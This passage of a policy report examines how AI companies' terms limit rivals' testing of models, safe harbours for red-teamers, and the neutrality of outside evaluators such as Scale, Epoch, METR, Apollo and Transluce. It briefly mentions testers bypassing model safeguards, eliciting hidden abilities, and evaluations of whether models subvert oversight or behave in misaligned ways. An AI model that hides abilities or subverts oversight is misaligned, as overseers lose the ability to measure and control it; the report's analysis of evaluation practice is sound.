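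Anthropic's promise of continued access suggests a narrower reading, but it doesn't separate safety work from product planning either. The promise covers "benchmarking", which includes comparing models on coding tasks. A hacking test is even harder to classify because its results serve both purposes. If Claude breaks into 60 servers and GPT into 40, OpenAI's safety team learns that better elicitation may show GPT to be more dangerous than it looked, and its product team learns that customers may prefer Claude for security work.

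A contract could regulate competitive testing better by limiting how testers use the results than by limiting why they run the tests. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model and publish its scores, so a competitor gains little by measuring them itself. The transcripts are more valuable because engineers can train models on them. Anthropic could therefore let a rival's testers run any comparisons, provided that nobody trained on the transcripts or used the account to write product code. It would have trouble checking compliance, as it does with its current rules.

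Under its terms of service, a seller can also decide for itself what a competitor's purpose is and cut off access the same day, whereas under the antitrust bill before Congress, a court would decide a company's purpose. Google, for example, may suspend a customer immediately if it suspects competitive use of its AI services.

### How the AI terms differ from DeWitt clauses

AI terms and DeWitt clauses both protect sellers from unwelcome uses of their products by competitors, but they restrict different activities, as the table shows.

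| | DeWitt clause | AI companies' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | Publishing test results | Building competing products and training on outputs |
| Who has to worry | Any customer who wants to publish a test | Mainly competitors, although Anthropic's ban on training covers everyone |
| What testers can still do | Test privately, or publish without naming the product | Often publish scores, but not bypass safeguards without permission |
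| How the seller enforces it | Demands a retraction or sues | Cuts off access |
| What the seller fears losing | Sales, after a bad result | Sales, and abilities that a rival copies |

An AI company can enforce limits on testing more easily than Oracle could, because it runs the model on its own servers and can notice a test and stop it halfway through. A company that had installed Oracle's database on its own computers could finish a test before Oracle knew about it. An AI company has less need to ban publication if it can stop an unwelcome test before there are results to publish.

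Sellers in both industries can argue that bad tests mislead customers. Supporters of the Network Associates rule said reviewers who asked for consent would get the latest version of the software and could review it more accurately. Databases are also hard to configure, so an inexperienced tester can easily make a fast one look slow. Small Datum accepted this but thought the argument was in bad faith, because sellers have not always pursued the truth in their own benchmarks.

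The argument is stronger for AI models than for databases, since a model can score twice as high in one scaffold as in another. A competitor could publish a poor score for Claude by choosing a scaffold that suits it badly. But requiring testers to disclose their methods is a better remedy than requiring the seller's consent. Disclosure lets the seller show what went wrong in a bad test. A seller that can veto publication will be tempted to block accurate tests too. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that benchmarks are imperfect but useful. He works for PlanetScale, a database company that once had its own DeWitt clause.

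AI companies have a reason for restrictions that Oracle never had, which is that a rival can train a model on another model's answers. This is called distillation, and nobody could have rebuilt Oracle's database from benchmark results in a similar way. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic has long worried about distillation by foreign competitors, especially Chinese ones, and that identity checks on consumers could make it harder. The antitrust bill would protect cooperation against distillation by four foreign countries but not by American rivals, so contracts matter more for restricting American rivals.

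This is a good reason to ban training on outputs but a weak one to ban testing, because a tester who deletes the transcripts after scoring them has copied nothing. Still, a thousand test runs look much like distillation to the seller, since both involve many difficult questions from one account. Even a few transcripts can be valuable, as Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good demonstration to unlock most of a hidden ability.

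Critics argue that DeWitt clauses hide defects. Wheeler, in *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal*, says that sellers often refuse to approve thorough research because good benchmarks expose a product's weaknesses. He adds that many researchers never begin such work because they know they won't be able to publish it. Nobody can count these missing studies, so it is hard to tell how much harm the clauses have done.

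AI researchers and companies constantly publish model scores, so the terms have evidently not stopped ordinary benchmarking. They are more likely to discourage work that requires jailbreaks or training on outputs. That includes some of the most important safety research, because an undiscovered ability to make weapons or hack hospitals is more dangerous than poor database performance.

### Safe harbours for independent testers

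*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith for research that the companies' terms prohibit (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Testers need both promises because a company can end a study without suing, by closing the tester's account.

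OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement and Google Cloud's terms contain no such promises. Anthropic has gone further by letting approved users get Claude with adjusted safeguards through two programs named in its *Usage Policy*, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. It may also agree on different restrictions with government customers, which could help a public body such as UK AISI.

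These programmes help with elicitation because adjusted safeguards reduce the time testers waste on refusals. But they are not a safe harbour, because Anthropic decides who qualifies and its service terms let it suspend or end a programme. The *Usage Policy* protects security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. A tester can therefore use Claude to attack a practice server, but not to break through Claude's own safeguards.

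Companies have reasons to prefer giving researchers permission over making a general promise not to close their accounts. A criminal caught asking for nerve agent recipes could claim to be a researcher, and a company that had made such a promise would have to investigate before acting. The company could reduce this problem by asking testers to register beforehand. If an independent body decided who qualified, the company's critics could get access as easily as friendly evaluators.

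A safe harbour for independent researchers would help rivals less. A competitor's testing team may act in good faith, but it works for a company that would profit from the transcripts. Rivals probably need a written agreement like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026, in which each company promised not to keep the other's data. Such an agreement could also list the testers' accounts, specify which safeguards they may bypass, and require notice to the account owner before it loses access to a model during a test.

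## The neutrality of evaluators that serve rival developers

Competing developers don't have to test each other's models if they trust the same outside evaluator. Each can give the evaluator its model and its best scaffold without showing them to its rivals or accepting their terms of service. OpenAI told METR in 2025 that it had shared any elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. An evaluator that gets such help from several developers holds secrets about each one that the others would like to know.

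Whether developers can trust an evaluator with those secrets, and whether the public can trust its reports, depends on five things.

| Part of neutrality | What a neutral evaluator would have |
|---|---|
| Ownership | No developer among its owners |
| Funding | Enough other money to survive losing any one developer's support |
| Access | Access that a developer can't withdraw to punish an unwelcome result |
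| Reuse | Rules against using one developer's secrets for another's benefit, or for its own products |
| Publication | The right to publish a conclusion that the developer dislikes |

An evaluator can be neutral in some respects but not in others. A charity that takes no money from developers may still go easy on them because it needs their permission to test unreleased models.

### Meta's investment in Scale AI

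Scale AI sold developers much of the human work that goes into post-training. Its contractors labelled data, wrote example answers and rated models' outputs for customers including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. A supplier can learn a lot from such orders. If a developer asks for 10,000 expert solutions to network security problems, the supplier can guess what the developer's next model will do well.

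Scale also tested models. In May 2024, it launched the SEAL leaderboards, which ranked models from competing developers on questions that Scale kept private so that nobody could train on them. That year, the US Defense Department hired Scale to develop ways of testing language models for military use. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside company to test models on its behalf.

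Four months later, Meta, one of many investors in Scale since 2024, paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake, which valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on superintelligence but kept his seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

Within days of Meta's deal for a stake in Scale, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and that Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Meta's competitors feared that it would learn their research plans from the data they ordered and the prototypes they sent for rating. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but it had started winding this down months before the deal, so its departure is weaker evidence that Meta's stake drove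 customers away.

Scale replied that it was still independent and would protect its customers' data. Meta's shares had no voting rights, so Meta could not use them to replace Scale's management, which gave this reply some support. But Meta would profit from Scale's success, one of Scale's directors now worked for Meta, and customers could not easily check what he learned.

In July 2025, Scale cut 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors. Droege said the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly, so the lost customers were probably not the only cause of the cuts. Scale continued its testing work and in September published SWE-Bench Pro, the original version of the software benchmark that Dan and colleagues later used to compare scaffolds. Scale could test released models through public APIs without their developers' trust, but it would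 have needed that trust to use a developer's private scaffold.

The one documented leak had little to do with Meta's ownership. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale had kept contractor instructions in online documents that anyone with the link could open. The documents included confidential material about projects for Google, xAI and Meta itself. Scale turned off public sharing and said it would investigate. The reporting did not show that Meta had used its stake to get a competitor's data.

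Google therefore left because of what Meta might learn, without proof that Meta had learned anything. That was reasonable with its research plans at stake, because a rival can't unlearn a secret and Google might never have found out about a leak.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Meta bought part of an evaluator, and OpenAI funded a benchmark called FrontierMath. The research group Epoch AI introduced this set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

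OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. In January 2025, Epoch explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them.

OpenAI's access to the problems is documented, but it is only suspected of training on them. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems, which was lower than OpenAI's own result. OpenAI's result came from an earlier version of o3, with more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems. Any of these could explain much of the difference.

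The withheld solutions allow a better check. A model that solves 25% of the problems OpenAI could study should solve about 12 of 50 equally difficult problems that OpenAI could not study. If it solved only five, the gap would probably not be due to chance. Without such a check, a competitor with a lower score can't tell whether its model is worse at mathematics or OpenAI had an advantage in preparing for the test.

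### Evaluators that sell training tasks

An evaluator can also profit from what it learns by selling training environments. These are automatically graded tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning, and they can be almost identical to the tasks in an evaluation. Three former Epoch employees founded Mechanize in 2025 to build such environments for AI developers. People who have worked on evaluations can use what they learned there without taking any test questions with them. For example, someone who knows that the best agents give up when a server returns an unexpected error can build a training task that targets this weakness.

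The concern is a possible conflict of interest, not a documented leak. The same skills can improve both tests and training, but a company that sells to the developers it tests has a reason to please them. It may also earn more if its tests expose weaknesses that its own training environments can fix. Scale had this conflict before Meta's 2025 purchase, because it both ranked models and sold data for improving them.

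Other products create milder conflicts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) appears on a website that also invites visitors to try Watcher, Apollo's own product. Developers would want to know whether anything Apollo learned from their monitoring systems could end up in Watcher.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In October 2026, Anthropic started giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety evidence, such as information about computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this evidence and publish conclusions from it. They should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

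Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. METR's own rights were weaker until recently. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of a review that METR published on October 20 but had agreed to earlier, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions.

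Two METR reports from November 5 give better evidence of how the new approach works. For one of the reports, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

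METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's stated reason, which was that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

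When Anthropic redacts a training method, its rivals lose nothing they were entitled to, but the public cannot check METR's reasoning. Redaction can therefore keep an evaluator neutral between competitors while making its conclusion harder to trust.

The other report suggests that METR can publish conclusions Anthropic may not like. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

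In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges notes that accountants would usually have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

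The November review weakens the claim that METR can't disagree with Anthropic, but it doesn't address the concern that Anthropic could revoke METR's access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace. Funding is less of a worry, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and doesn't need Anthropic's money. However, it still needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building, which donors can't provide.

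### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

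The individual arrangements differ, as the table shows.

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Particular terms or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to subvert oversight | OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and tests its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
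| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations for six weeks | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses what happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and approves of the choice of evaluators, but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A sale would have raised the same question for Goodfire's other customers that Meta's stake in Scale raised for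 Scale's customers.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the Transluce staff who work there. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can appeal over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also receives the unredacted report. This is a useful protection because Transluce can't publish its findings about internal models, though the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

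Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. Transluce says it doesn't have that access.

Narrower access may make an evaluator less useful, but it also limits how many secrets the evaluator could take to a rival developer. This matters most for METR, whose staff are now inside Anthropic and are due to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Its agreed work at OpenAI includes elicitation experiments. METR may soon know more about each company's elicitation methods than the other company does.

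### How METR separates its clients' secrets

METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers who work on an unreleased model's evaluation can see its outputs, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to one another. They make a private copy of METR's agent code for each evaluation. If OpenAI suggests a change to the code, METR can make the change in that copy without sharing it with Anthropic.

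METR shares its own methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes many of them, but these methods are hard to separate from what its researchers learn at developers. Suppose a researcher learns at OpenAI that an agent performs much better when it writes a test before attacking a server, and six months later adds the same instruction to METR's general scaffold. METR's access controls can't show whether the idea came from OpenAI, a public paper or the researcher.

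Outsiders may also steal what an evaluator knows. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March and had probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds the secrets of four developers is an attractive target, since one break-in could expose them all.

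Secrets can also leak from an evaluator to a developer that sees its methods. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether they kept records of evaluators' tests. One said it would ask the evaluators for permission, and another offered not to retain data on request, if technically feasible. METR disclosed that when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave it versions with visible reasoning but no guarantee against data retention. If an evaluator ran one developer's secret scaffold on a rival's model under those terms, the scaffold's instructions would pass through the rival's servers.

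### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes three reasons to hire an outside assessor. For confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own tests, perhaps by repeating them. For robustness, it applies different methods of its own. For supplementation, it adds expertise or staff to the developer's testing team.

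An assessor that repeats a developer's tests may need the developer's exact prompts and scoring rules, while one that supplements a developer's testing team shares its own knowledge with the developer. An assessor that confirms one company's hacking tests in March and helps a competitor design tests in June could therefore carry methods from the first company to the second without either agreeing to share them.

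The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need and protecting training data and weights. It also wants assessors to prove they can keep secrets before receiving any. It acknowledges that assessors may be unable to repeat a test in full if the techniques would reveal a company's intellectual property. In that case, an assessor might judge a test sound without having tried the most important method.

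The report calls for independent judgement but has no rules on conflicts of interest, such as whether a developer may own part of an assessor, whether an assessor may sell training data, or how long an assessor's staff should wait before working for a rival. It leaves funding and the protocols for sharing findings as future work. The omission is surprising because Scale's customers had left only two months earlier. OpenAI's November 2026 protocols do cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

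### How an evaluator could become a hub

Competition lawyers call an arrangement "hub-and-spoke" when competitors coordinate through a company that deals with all of them. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a US appeals court upheld a finding against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The makers did not want to lose those sales to one another, so the retailer assured each that its competitors would limit their sales too. The illegal part was the understanding among the makers, although they had reached it through the retailer.

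An evaluator could do something similar with good intentions. Suppose it asks three developers not to release their next hacking agents until it has tested them with a new scaffold. Each agrees only after the evaluator says that the other two will too. A court could treat this as an agreement among competitors to delay their products, even if the developers never met.

The evaluator could also pass information between rival developers, which can break competition law even if they never agree on prices. The US Justice Department sued Agri Stats in 2023, alleging that its detailed reports on costs, output and prices had helped competing meat processors raise prices. An evaluator would take a comparable risk if it told each developer how well the others' unreleased agents worked, what they cost to run and when they would launch.

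European law can punish the intermediary even if it sells nothing in the market. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines totalling €348,000 on a consultancy that had organised meetings and handled sales data for a cartel of chemical makers.

Ordinary independent testing is very different from these cases. If an evaluator tests three models and tells each developer only its own result, the developers have not coordinated. A leak doesn't necessarily create an unlawful agreement either. If an employee of the evaluator secretly gives Anthropic's scaffold to OpenAI, Anthropic is a victim and could sue for breach of contract or theft of a trade secret. Hub-and-spoke liability becomes more likely when the developers know that information is passing between them and rely on it.

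For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR worked with four rival developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each, and each approved what the public report could disclose about it. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the developers, to preserve working relationships rather than as a competition law measure. This also made the report less useful for learning about a competitor.

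This arrangement made the public report less informative. Any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. However, the companies could not veto the final report. This gave METR more independence than it had in its 2025 test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

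### What each safeguard costs

No single safeguard deals with all these dangers, and several make the tests worse.

| Safeguard | Danger it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams for each developer | Staff carry a method from one company to another | The evaluator needs more experts, and its teams learn less from one another |
| Aggregated reports | A developer learns a rival's results or plans | Readers can't tell which company has a problem |
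| Limits on reuse | The evaluator puts a secret method into its general tools or products | It tests other models with weaker methods than it knows |
| Public bodies as testers | A developer buys the evaluator or becomes its main source of money | Testing depends on government budgets, staff and politics |

Separate teams for each developer are hard to staff because, as the Forum notes, few people combine elicitation skill with knowledge of weapons or hacking. An evaluator with four such people could assign one to each of four developers, but each person would work without a colleague to check for mistakes.

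Aggregation protects secrets poorly when there are only a few companies. Suppose three developers' agents solve 50, 60 and 70 tasks, and the evaluator publishes only the average, 60. The developer that scored 50 can work out that its rivals' scores total 130. If the report adds that the best agent solved 70, that developer knows all three scores. Until 2023, American guidance for healthcare surveys, which other industries also used, treated an exchange of data between competitors as safe only if at least five companies contributed to each figure, none supplied more than 25% of it, and the data were more than three months old. A report on three leading developers could not meet the five-company minimum, and results that old may come too late to warn anyone about a new model.

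Limits on reuse protect inventors but can bring back the elicitation gap. Suppose an evaluator learns a technique at one company that raises a model's hacking score from 50 to 64, and safeguards become necessary at 60. If its contract with that company forbids using the technique elsewhere, the evaluator may score a second company's equally capable model at 50 and clear it. The evaluator would know that its test was too weak but might not be free to explain why.

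A better contract would let the evaluator run the technique on other developers' models without revealing it to those developers. This works only if the developer being tested can't read the evaluator's prompts and transcripts, so that developer needs either to promise not to keep them or to let the evaluator run the model on the evaluator's computers. Running the model there may mean handing over the weights, which developers usually want to protect even more than a scaffold. The developer that invented the technique might also demand payment, because the test helps a competitor.

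Public bodies are the best answer to the problem that Scale's customers faced, because a rival developer can't buy a stake in them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's existing work with the American and British bodies under voluntary agreements. But voluntary agreements leave developers in control of access, and a company may hesitate to give its best hacking scaffold to a government that also runs intelligence agencies. Public bodies also hire contractors, whose ownership can change. When the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale in February 2025, Meta was one of Scale's many investors, but by June it owned almost half of the company. A government that wants neutral tests would need the right to end such a contract when the contractor's ownership changes, and its own staff who could take over the work.
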